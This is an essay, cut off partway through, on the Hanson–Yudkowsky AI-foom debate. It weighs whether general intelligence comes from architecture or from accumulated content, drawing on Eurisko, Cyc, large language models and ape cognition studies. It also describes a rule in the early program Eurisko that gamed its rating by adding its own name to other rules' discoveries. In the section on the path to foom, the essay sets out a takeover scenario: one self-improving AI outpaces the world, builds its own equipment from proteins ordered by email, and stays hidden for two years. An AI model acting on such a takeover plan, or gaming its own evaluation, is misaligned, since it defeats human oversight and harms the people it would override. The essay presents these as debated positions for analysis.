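# Does general intelligence come from architecture or from accumulated knowledge? The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute after large language models

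## What did the two sides mean by architecture and content?

The AI-foom debate is a long-running disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how machine intelligence will arrive. "Foom" is slang for one AI system rising, within weeks or less, from weak to more capable than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely enough to plan for, and Hanson thinks it is very unlikely. Their forecasts rest on different views of what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky mainly credits its architecture, meaning the general design by which it learns and thinks, while Hanson mainly credits its content, meaning the knowledge, skills, routines and strategies it has accumulated.

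Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, from June to December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. MIRI collected the posts, a transcript of the Jane Street debate and some later essays in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In October 2017 Yudkowsky reopened the argument in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, citing a Go program that had become superhuman without studying any human games. Hanson replied, and the argument has continued since.

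Hanson put the dispute most briefly at Jane Street, where he said it came down in part to "an inclination toward architecture or content". On the architecture view, a builder who finds the right clever structure needs to add little else, because the structure will build itself up once it is connected to sense organs or the Internet. Hanson held the content view, that a mind is powerful because it has many good things in it and that its large-scale design matters much less. Yudkowsky had already stated his side in a list of positions in December 2008, where he wrote that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, which is different from knowing many things.

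The contrast between architecture and content predates Hanson's and Yudkowsky's use of it. Hanson had quoted a 1993 article by R. V. Guha and Douglas Lenat, who were building Cyc, a vast database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Guha and Lenat called content the bottleneck of AI and made fun of "empty AIR", their acronym for architecture, implementation and representation. Cyc divided the work in a way that later systems do not, with programmers writing the software and other staff typing in the facts, so architecture and content were easy to tell apart.

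### How current systems learn

In 2008 Hanson listed two feasible routes to machine intelligence. Programmers could write it directly, or they could scan a human brain and run a copy. In the systems that have since come to dominate the field, programmers write the learning procedure and the systems learn nearly everything else from examples, so they fit neither description well.

Most of them are neural networks, which are programs that pass information through layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a number called a weight, which sets its strength, and together the weights determine what the network does with an input. The examples the network learns from are called its training data. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, when the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.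 An image network learns without being told what to look for. Its first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

The transformer is the network design behind most leading general-purpose models. Its "attention" mechanism picks out which parts of the input are relevant to one another, such as which words in a sentence matter most for its meaning.

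Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, most of it by people. The result, before any further training, is called a base model, and it can continue a text. Developers may then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, a checker marks the answer, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A Go program can learn the same way by playing against itself, which is called self-play.

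All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The word can also mean the chips that do it. Compute is hard to place in the old debate because it is neither architecture nor content, though it limits how much of either a developer can use.

### What each word can cover

In its narrowest sense, architecture is the way a network's parts connect, whatever the network later learns. Engineers use the word this way when they speak of the transformer architecture. Yudkowsky has always used it more broadly. When he wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had a simpler architecture than earlier versions, he meant the whole learning method, including its use of one network instead of two and the way that network trained by playing against itself. At Jane Street he applied the word to fully formed brains, with their fifty-two major areas on each side of the cortex, and to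 whatever separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's.

In the December 2008 list, Yudkowsky equated architecture with "knowledge" of a special sort, such as knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings. Ten days earlier he had tried to sort such things into levels. He put cognitive algorithms, the hidden processes that do the thinking, at one level and knowledge, such as how gravity works, at another. Between them he put "metaknowledge", meaning discoveries about how to discover, with science as his main example. He granted that in an AI the line between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true is blurred in theory, but thought that one could often draw it in practice. He defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. This complicates the distinction between architecture and knowledge,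 because an insight into thinking begins as a researcher's knowledge and becomes architecture once the researcher builds a machine around it.

"Content" can also mean several things. If it means facts that people type in, the question is settled against it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong that scores the debate's predictions some fifteen years later, reports that the Cyc database contains 25 million axioms by its maker's count and that the most advanced AI systems don't use them. Hanson had called Cyc's approach reasonable, while Yudkowsky had called it hopeless and proposed replacing every English word in the database with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. The retrospective gives this point to Yudkowsky without hesitation, though it has Hanson slightly ahead overall.

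Hanson always meant more by content than typed-in facts. The retrospective lists what else a civilisation's content might include: everything in its books, unwritten skills such as how to swing an axe or calm a crying baby, and economic and social relationships that no single person holds in their head. The written part can serve as training data, and a model that depends on it depends quite directly on human content.

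Content also includes what a network has learned and stores in its weights, which need not come from people. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and still learned a great deal about Go in training. It is therefore evidence against the need for human content, but little evidence against the need for content in general.

Trained weights are hard to classify because both words can apply to them. Suppose that pretraining leaves a language model with a routine for long division. The routine looks like content because no programmer wrote it and it is one of a vast number the model learned from its data. It also looks like architecture because it is an algorithm by which the model thinks, and so part of the structure of the finished mind. Hanson and Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty at Jane Street. When Yudkowsky pointed to his head and spoke of "this algorithm", Hanson answered that there were millions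 of algorithms in there. A little later Hanson conceded that Yudkowsky might use "architecture" for most of what Hanson called "content", and added that a million little pieces of architecture are more or less content.

That remark is probably the most useful one in the record, because it shows that Hanson distinguished architecture from content mainly by the number and size of the ideas that make a mind work. Architecture meant a few large ideas, and content meant a great many small ones, whether facts or procedures. Four days after the debate he described the key issue in similar terms, asking how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He also said that the advantages of silicon and of self-modifiable code do not count as architectural insights, since every competing team has them. Yudkowsky had relied on one of these advantages when he held up a laptop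 and compared its two billion cycles a second with the brain's two hundred.

The verdict on the whole dispute can therefore depend on how these terms are defined. The code that specifies a language model's wiring and learning procedure is short compared with what the model learns, which seems to favour Yudkowsky, but the model learns from an enormous body of human knowledge in text, which seems to favour Hanson. Readers who commented on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* divided along these lines over the same systems. One took Hanson's view to imply that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering. Another thought Hanson was right about human content, because the systems then causing excitement relied so heavily on imitating human experts, but sided with Yudkowsky on a different point, because developers mostly trained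 new systems without reusing old ones. Neither reader misread the evidence, but they were testing different claims, so any verdict on the debate has to specify which claim it is about.

### From insight to foom

The distinction mattered to both men because a forecast depended on it. Hanson set out the inference in July 2011, trying to state Yudkowsky's case fairly before rejecting it, roughly as follows.

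1. Powerful insights into how to think in general remain undiscovered. Each requires a rebuilt mind, so human researchers cannot adopt them in their own heads.
2. AI research reaches a pivotal level, at which one team finds the last insight it needs and builds an AI around it.
3. This AI finds further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, even if those teams share their results.
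4. The AI rebuilds itself around each new insight, which speeds up the search for the next. (One insight of extraordinary power could do the same work in a single step.)
5. It becomes so good at learning that it gathers specific knowledge faster than everyone else. It started out knowing almost nothing, and after a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together.
6. The gain stays with this one system, which can now outcompete the world or take it over.

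Hanson denies the first premise. He accepts that architectural insights exist but thinks that powerful ones are quite rare. His reason, according to a later summary of his views by the research group AI Impacts, is that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. On that view, there is no final insight for a team to find. A team that makes an advance gets somewhat better at some tasks, and other teams copy the advance.

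At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers still needed about ten major insights to understand intelligence: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He thought a machine might need only one or two insights that others lacked to pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson found this incredible, because he thought a box in a basement that hardly knows anything would need a whole series of them.

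Hanson conceded much of the rest. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on a related dispute, describes him as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. That is right about the many small inventions but can mislead about speed, since Hanson said at Jane Street that the world economy might grow much faster with machine intelligence in it. He doubted that one small project would produce that growth. Yudkowsky recognized this, writing in 2008 that most critics objected to the "fast" part of foom, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part.

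The argument can fail even if its first premise is true. A handful of insights could account for most of the progress in AI without giving anyone a lasting lead, if rival teams read about each one or discovered it themselves a few weeks later. Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap when he separated the question of whether the potential for such a leap exists from the question of whether one project would hold it. Hanson himself described a route to a sudden local gain that needs no insight into thinking. A computer copy of a scanned brain is useless until it is almost exactly right, and then all the content of a human mind becomes available at once. If computing were cheap by then, the first laboratory to succeed could run many copies. Hanson judged this combination relatively unlikely, but because it is possible, evidence that content matters is not necessarily evidence against foom.

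The two men's odds concern a narrower event than the dispute as a whole. On 18 November 2008 Hanson considered the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at less than 1%, and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky did not dispute that figure in his printed reply and objected only to receiving credit for the idea. By Hanson's account, both men thought machine intelligence itself was more likely than not to arrive within a century. The Jane Street audience voted on a different question, whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. The motion led by 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 after it. Hanson claimed little credit, remarking that contrarians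 usually win such debates.

Accounts of foom also differ in speed and scale. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes restates the classic scenario, in which a small team's system rises within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or hours, but ten days later he said that a rise lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

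## How did each side argue its case from 2008 to 2013?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that much depended on how many powerful insights into thinking were still undiscovered, but neither could count them directly. Yudkowsky argued mostly from the human brain, which he thought was too small and too badly designed to depend on many such insights. Hanson argued mostly from economics, where he saw good results coming from many small improvements. They also drew opposite lessons from the same test case, two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat.

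### Yudkowsky's case: a small genome and a slow brain

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued that researchers probably did not have to master a thousand deep mathematical insights before they could build a mind. He started from the size of the human genome, which has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. He thought at least 90% of this was junk, which leaves about 75 megabytes to specify the entire body, including the brain. Evolution had also worked very slowly. If two parents have sixteen children and only two of those breed, selection has halved the number three times, which amounts to three bits of design information. The brain, he said, was "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system.

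Hanson did not dispute the figures, but argued that a brain is powerful because of how much it contains. The genome limits only what people are born with. Adults have also spent decades learning from others, and the length of human DNA is a poor guide to how much there was to learn. Hanson counted part of what people inherit as content too, since animals had been accumulating useful mental equipment for millions of years before humans existed. The genome limits that part only loosely. Seventy-five megabytes is small for an operating system, but it has room for a thousand design features of 75 kilobytes each. The genome's size therefore rules out a hugely complicated inborn design, but does not show whether the number of insights is nearer ten or a thousand.

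Yudkowsky reached his figure of about ten differently. He used Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning, which he regarded as an insight into the nature of causality, as a unit of measurement. He then considered what an encyclopedia of cognitive science described as understood and what it described as still mysterious, and guessed how many more insights of Pearl's size would fill the gap. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments and hard to quantify.

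Yudkowsky cited humanity as the precedent for his later guess that one or two insights might be enough. He argued that natural selection had taken millions of years to build up content, and then a new architecture appeared that could produce it in hours. Hanson replied that people had managed this by accumulating culture, and asked whether machines would accumulate some further "metaculture" that people lack. Yudkowsky did not name one and turned instead to the question of speed.

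Yudkowsky set out the argument from speed in December 2008. Neurons fire a hundred or so times a second, so the brain must do any one-second task in roughly a hundred successive steps. He suspected that the brain made up for this slowness by using its billions of cells in parallel, mostly to look up stored answers. Computer chips would not have this limit. Software that thought as people do but a million times faster would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds and all the time since Socrates in about 21 hours (Yudkowsky said eight). Because computers had improved so far ahead of AI theory, he expected a large and sudden jolt when somebody found out how to use them for thinking.

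Hanson answered that people had owned fast computers for decades without much effect on the economy's growth rate. He said innovation depended far more on having good ideas and trying them in the right places. Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets. An audience member then objected that even a very fast thinker has to wait for mines and factories. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One is unimpressed because the human brain cannot control ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, and so cannot give its owner new limbs or venom. People got round this by building factories, and Yudkowsky thought an AI could likewise build its own equipment, perhaps starting with proteins ordered by email from laboratories that delivered in 72 hours. Hanson mostly agreed that a box with the mental capacity of the rest of civilisation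 could do a great deal, but he wanted to know how it would get that capacity.

Yudkowsky's low opinion of the brain also led him to estimate that a mind needs relatively little computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast how powerful the supercomputers of 2008 would be, and judged that they would match a human brain. Yudkowsky thought the forecast of computing power was more or less right but suspected that Moravec had overestimated how much a mind needs. He thought someone who knew how could build a mind roughly as formidable as a person's on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

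Yudkowsky's view of chess helps explain why he expected so little from compute alone. His colleague Michael Vassar had observed that people seem to gain chess rating in proportion to the hours they study, while a search program usually needs exponentially more computing for the same gains. This did not surprise Yudkowsky, because Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves, while Kasparov searched through the regularities of the game. On this view, a better method of thinking improves performance far more than additional computing power does.

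Yudkowsky's desktop estimate was badly wrong as a prediction of how capable AI would arrive. Leading systems now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, much of it for compute. Hanson came closer in 2011, when he wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". Yudkowsky's estimate is harder to refute as a claim about what is possible, since there may be an undiscovered design that needs far less compute. But that claim doesn't support his side of the argument, because it assumes that powerful undiscovered insights exist, which was the point in dispute.

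Besides the comparison with chimpanzees, Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests that intelligence has a common cause. Hanson replied that the pattern could also arise because clever people tend to have children with one another, because different abilities support each other, or because brains differ in some general chemical resource. None of these explanations requires clever people to have a feature of brain design that others lack. Yudkowsky also cited many simple puzzles that people reliably get wrong, such as choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule about what is printed on them. Hanson thought that any mind has to balance accuracy against speed and use of resources, and doubted that these failings did people much harm in real decisions.

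Yudkowsky saw the invention of science as an example of one discovery about thinking that led to progress in many fields. Hanson replied that it had required enough people in contact with one another, but no change to anybody's brain. This reply seems to me more damaging to Yudkowsky's case than Hanson's other replies would be even if they were true, because rival teams can also copy a discovery that people can adopt without new brains.

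### Hanson's case: New York and the economics of innovation

Hanson compared minds to cities in a February 2010 blog post. Land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, not counting the buildings. Anyone who could make people expect equally good company on another plot fifty miles square could sell that land for trillions. Yet nobody deeply understands why New York works so well, and much of its layout dates from the days of horses and typewriters. Hanson imagined a group of geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one, use the profits to improve the theory, and eventually enslave everyone else. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because making a city work is "mostly getting lots of details right". He thought the same was true of minds, because their parts depend on one another so intricately that no designer knows enough to replace the whole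 at once.

At Jane Street he asked the audience to imagine someone building a city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes, and predicted that few people would move there. This version of the analogy is weaker than the one in the blog post. People stay in New York largely because other people are there, and a new mind does not need to attract residents. The point about interdependent parts applies better to minds, although programmers can start again far more easily than city builders can.

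Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was judging architecture from a world in which it hardly varies. If a complex piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, the chance of a person having all ten is about 0.1%. Natural selection can't favor machinery that almost never works, so complex adaptations have to build up one piece at a time, with each piece spreading through the species before the next becomes useful. As a result, all people have the same basic brain design, barring injury or a genetic defect. Comparing people with each other therefore makes knowledge and skill seem to explain everything. Yudkowsky said that one has to look at another species to see what architecture contributes.

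In July 2011 Hanson listed five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare. He began with research on innovation, which he read as showing that most value comes from many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer, and they usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so an insight into thinking in general would have about the widest scope possible. Improvements also come from many different users and builders, which puts a team working alone at a disadvantage. At the debate he had given the example of programming languages, which improve faster when more people use them. Yudkowsky said he slightly suspected that Jane Street used its own language. Hanson granted that a private tool can suit its owners better, but said that fewer people would help improve it.

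Yudkowsky accepted a good deal of this for human inventors. Hanson had once asked him why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and planned to use better tools to build still better ones, had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that if a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses and buys or borrows the rest, a 50% improvement in its own research raises its overall progress by only 0.5%. By contrast, an AI that could redesign its own thinking could generate most of its progress internally. Past innovators could not redesign their brains, so how far their history applies to such an AI depends on how much it could gain by doing so, which was the original question.

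Hanson also drew on his nine years in the field. He reported that older AI researchers found that supposedly new architectures were nearly always old ones rearranged and renamed. Yudkowsky had little respect for seniority in AI. He remarked, in answer to a question about government projects, that the most senior people were often those who had failed to build AI for the longest time. The remark is unkind but has some force, since experience in a field that has not yet succeeded is weak evidence about what success will require. But Yudkowsky's own estimate of ten insights rested on reading the same field's literature.

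Hanson also argued that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, and that recent ones came from combining many small contributions. He cited Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Both points are good evidence against giving architecture most of the credit, but only the point about small contributions supports content, because cheaper hardware provides compute, which is neither architecture nor content.

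A fourth reason concerned the three great accelerations in human history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Hanson wrote that each one at first raised only the rate of growth, and that its main cause seemed to be a better way of spreading innovations. Yudkowsky grew impatient with such arguments, and in June 2012 he complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a favourite historical comparison and refuses to consider any other. He said Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy.

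Hanson replied in February 2013 that he was offering only a weak starting estimate, not a law of history. Dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, he argued, but the overall growth rate had jumped suddenly and stayed up only three times. An AI's ability to change its own design would be one more factor, and most factors do not cause a jump. He preferred ideas that economists had already tested on real cases to new ones invented for the purpose. Yudkowsky had challenged this policy in 2008 by asking how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His policy is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but three past jumps are too few to establish what a fourth would look like.

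Hanson's remaining reason was the experience of Lenat, whose early work Yudkowsky admired as much as anyone's.

### Eurisko: why did it stop improving?

Lenat wrote Eurisko around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for inventing and revising other heuristics, even the ones that did the revising. For example, it started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said most of the intellectual effort went into finding a way to write the rules so that changing them did not simply break them.

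Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981 at a tournament for *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of ships within a fixed budget. A typical opponent brought about twenty large ships. Eurisko's fleet had ninety-six, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the tournament rules, and Eurisko won again the next year. Lenat went through the program's results each morning and deleted bad rules, and he credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. One bad rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

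Eurisko eventually stopped finding useful improvements, and Lenat could not get it going again. Yudkowsky compared it to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and each gain lets it find another one fifth as large, the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. He borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics for the size of each round of improvement relative to the one before, which is 0.2 in this example. If *k* stays below one by a fixed margin, the gains add up to a finite total. If it stays above one, each round is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would almost certainly do one or the other, because steady growth in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

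Yudkowsky thought Eurisko's *k* was too low because the program lacked insight. It changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, without understanding which changes were likely to help. Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive", when many ordinary inventions also widen the range of things people can improve. He also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation.

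Lenat believed that Eurisko had stopped because it knew too little. He had seen the same problem in an earlier program that explored mathematics. Each of that program's discoveries drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so the number of discoveries could not greatly exceed the number of heuristics he had supplied. Eurisko could invent new heuristics, but it relied on heuristics about heuristics to do so, and these ran out too. Lenat thought people avoid this limit because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge. For example, a doctor can think of surrounding an infection as a general surrounds an army.

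A program with more understanding might have kept going, but so might one with more knowledge. Eurisko's failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Lenat spent the rest of his career testing his own explanation, that Eurisko needed more knowledge.

### Cyc and the charge of fake knowledge

Lenat began Cyc in 1984. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes the method as writing down knowledge of the world as statements of logic and then finding ways to combine them into conclusions. The statements covered things too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. The plan was for staff to enter such knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough of it to read,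 ask questions and learn for itself.

In December 2008 Hanson defended Cyc in a post titled *I Heart Cyc*. He wrote that Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable, and he admired the size, scope and integration of the knowledge Cyc's staff had collected. He did not expect Cyc to produce human-level AI soon, because it had so small a fraction of common sense. But he said that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, other serious AI projects ought to import Cyc's, which they have not done.

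Yudkowsky thought that nearly everything in Cyc was "fake knowledge". A statement that Paris is the capital of France looks like knowledge to someone who reads English, but the program has only three symbols in a certain arrangement, which it can use only to produce other arrangements. He therefore proposed replacing the English names with random symbols to test what the program could still do. Deep Blue would pass, because it would play chess just as well whatever its programmers had called the pieces. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, but Yudkowsky thought the test would show that it had no knowledge of the real world.

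Hanson called this a terrible test. He argued that if every word a person spoke or heard were replaced with a random symbol, they could no longer hold a conversation, but nobody would conclude that they had known nothing. Yudkowsky answered that a chimpanzee could be trained to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order without learning anything about France. He added that a chimpanzee's mind was far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already did many things that chimpanzees cannot, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be a good weak ability to start from.

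Hanson was right that the test proves less than Yudkowsky wanted. Cyc's logic never depended on the English names, so it could draw the same conclusions after the change, and only its users would be confused. A language model already receives its text as arbitrary code numbers, and shuffling those numbers consistently before training would make essentially no difference to what it learned. The test does show how much of a program's apparent understanding comes from the person reading its output. Without the names, a program's understanding depends on how rich the remaining connections are, and Yudkowsky was right that Cyc's were not nearly rich enough.

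### What became of Cyc

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky said that Lenat's Cyc was supposed to take off once it had enough knowledge, and "it totally didn't". Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much would be enough. Yudkowsky called Lenat's theory "incrementally more and more falsified" rather than strictly unfalsifiable. A few days later, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

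In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. By the early 1990s he hoped that it would reach about ten million facts in 1994 or 1995 and would then learn more easily by reading than from its staff. In *Cyc*, an obituary of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

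Cyc found paying customers. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic all sought its help, with problems from terrorism to untidy databases. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc detected. An office chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. This was the kind of common sense Lenat wanted, and it worked. But the company selling Cyc was still interviewing experts and reading through clients' documents to supply it with knowledge, about twenty years after Lenat had hoped Cyc would be reading for itself.

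R. V. Guha, who had joined Lenat in mocking "empty AIR", later worked at Google and spoke to Stanford Magazine about Cyc's influence. He credited it with techniques for reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies. By his account, then, Cyc's most widespread influence was on implementation and representation, which its builders had considered secondary. Lenat himself never lost faith in Cyc's content, and shortly before his death in 2023 he argued for joining a system like Cyc to large language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, did not expect Cyc to be a ready-made replacement for such models, but thought that its goal of getting machines to reason about common sense remained unmet. He was writing about the models of 2023, and their successors are much more capable.

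Cyc's failure is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand. It is weaker evidence against content in general, because Lenat bet not only that a capable mind needs a vast amount of knowledge, but also that people could type in enough of it, that logic was the right form for it, and that a program with enough knowledge would begin to learn by itself. Wolfram "wholeheartedly" shared the belief that a vast amount of knowledge is needed, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Hanson could consistently do the same. This defence is risky because someone who can always blame the amount or the format never has to admit that focusing on content was a mistake.

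The failure of Hanson's prediction about learning weakened his position most. He had endorsed Lenat's view that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, but Cyc never learned to read, even after it held three times as many statements as Lenat had thought necessary. Knowledge in that form evidently does not produce an ability to learn. Yudkowsky had argued this in 2008, writing that without the brain's hidden algorithms a store of facts is only a tape recorder playing back human words. He still thought a mind needed content, and he expected an AI with the right algorithms to take a great deal of it from the Internet.

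## Did humans pull ahead of chimpanzees through better brains or through culture?

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a mind with the right algorithms can gather its own content was the human species. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split only a few million years ago. Since then humans have settled every continent and visited the Moon, while chimpanzees still forage in the forests of Africa. Nobody knows of another leap like it, so a theory of general intelligence has to account for this one. At their Jane Street debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about what had happened but not about the cause.

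### Two explanations of one leap

Yudkowsky argued that a small change in brain architecture can outweigh a very large stock of content. He said that chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with people, and that brain scans show almost exactly the same areas in both species, some of them larger in humans. He put the split between the species at five million years ago (six or seven is a more usual estimate), which he thought too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. He therefore called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake". Yet chimpanzees play no part in the economy. They have useful content of their own, such as knowing how to draw ants out of an anthill with a branch, but it does not put them ahead of humans in any branch of science.

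Hanson agreed that humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees but credited culture rather than a big advance in brain design. Chimpanzees have some culture too, he wrote in July 2011, but language made human culture more precise and portable, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He also thought that culture brings only minor benefits below some threshold. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the abilities needed to cross that threshold look like modest improvements on what chimpanzees can do: watching a neighbour closely, mapping the neighbour's movements onto one's own, and controlling the hands and mouth more finely. He added that a human raised without culture would not be much better than a chimpanzee.

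On this account, the big gain came from starting to accumulate culture, which a species can do only once. At Jane Street, Hanson asked how many more such steps there could be. He imagined giving a group of people somewhat better brains and leaving them in a forest. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more to build on.

Hanson also had a weaker reply, that chimpanzees fail in human society mostly because they won't take orders. People have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and he thought many of the others were clever enough to be useful. That may explain why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs like stacking shelves, but not why they can't do physics. Hanson answered that people with low IQs can't do physics either, and that nobody supposes they lack some special brain structure. But nearly all of those people speak a language fluently,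 which no chimpanzee does.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought the change in the brain was small, so evidence that human and chimpanzee brains are alike can't settle their dispute, although each used it. Yudkowsky thought this small change made each person a far better thinker, who could then produce content at great speed. Hanson thought it only made people somewhat better at learning from one another, and he attributed the rest of humans' advantage to the growing stock of content.

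### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two ideas much like these. The first, that humans simply have more general intelligence, predicts that children will beat apes at every kind of task. The second, that humans specialise in taking part in a culture, predicts that young children will do about as well as apes on tasks involving objects and much better on social tasks. The researchers compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet started writing, arithmetic or school.

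Each participant spent three to five hours on sixteen tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it was moved, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six were social, and included copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing gesture, and working out what somebody had tried and failed to do. On the physical tasks the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. On the social tasks the children got about 74% right, and both kinds of ape got between 33% and 36%.

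Hanson's account would predict this pattern, but it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were about two and a half and had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The two groups could score equally at those ages and still differ greatly in how much they can go on to learn. And if toddlers have an inborn talent for learning from other people, that talent is part of their architecture, in Yudkowsky's broad sense of the word.

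The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* later reported that baboons and macaques did about as well as apes on them, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported the same for ravens. If a raven can match a chimpanzee, a tie between a chimpanzee and a child is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent. The part of the battery closest to Hanson's argument, learning by watching a demonstration, had only three trials.

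Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list nine studies that compare apes directly with children, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. They argue that in all nine, the two groups differed in test setting, recruitment, procedure and practice. In the Herrmann study, their ages did not overlap either. Practice matters most, because children grow up among people who point at things and most captive apes do not. In one earlier study, children beat apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Other experiments have narrowed the social gap further. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look in advance at the place where somebody with a false belief about an object's location will search for it, which researchers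 once thought only humans could do.

Cages and strange procedures can't explain the whole pattern, because they would also have affected the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees kept pace with the children. Unequal practice with human gestures could explain much more of it. The experiment is therefore evidence that humans are better than chimpanzees at learning from humans, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage is inborn.

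### How much do people owe to culture?

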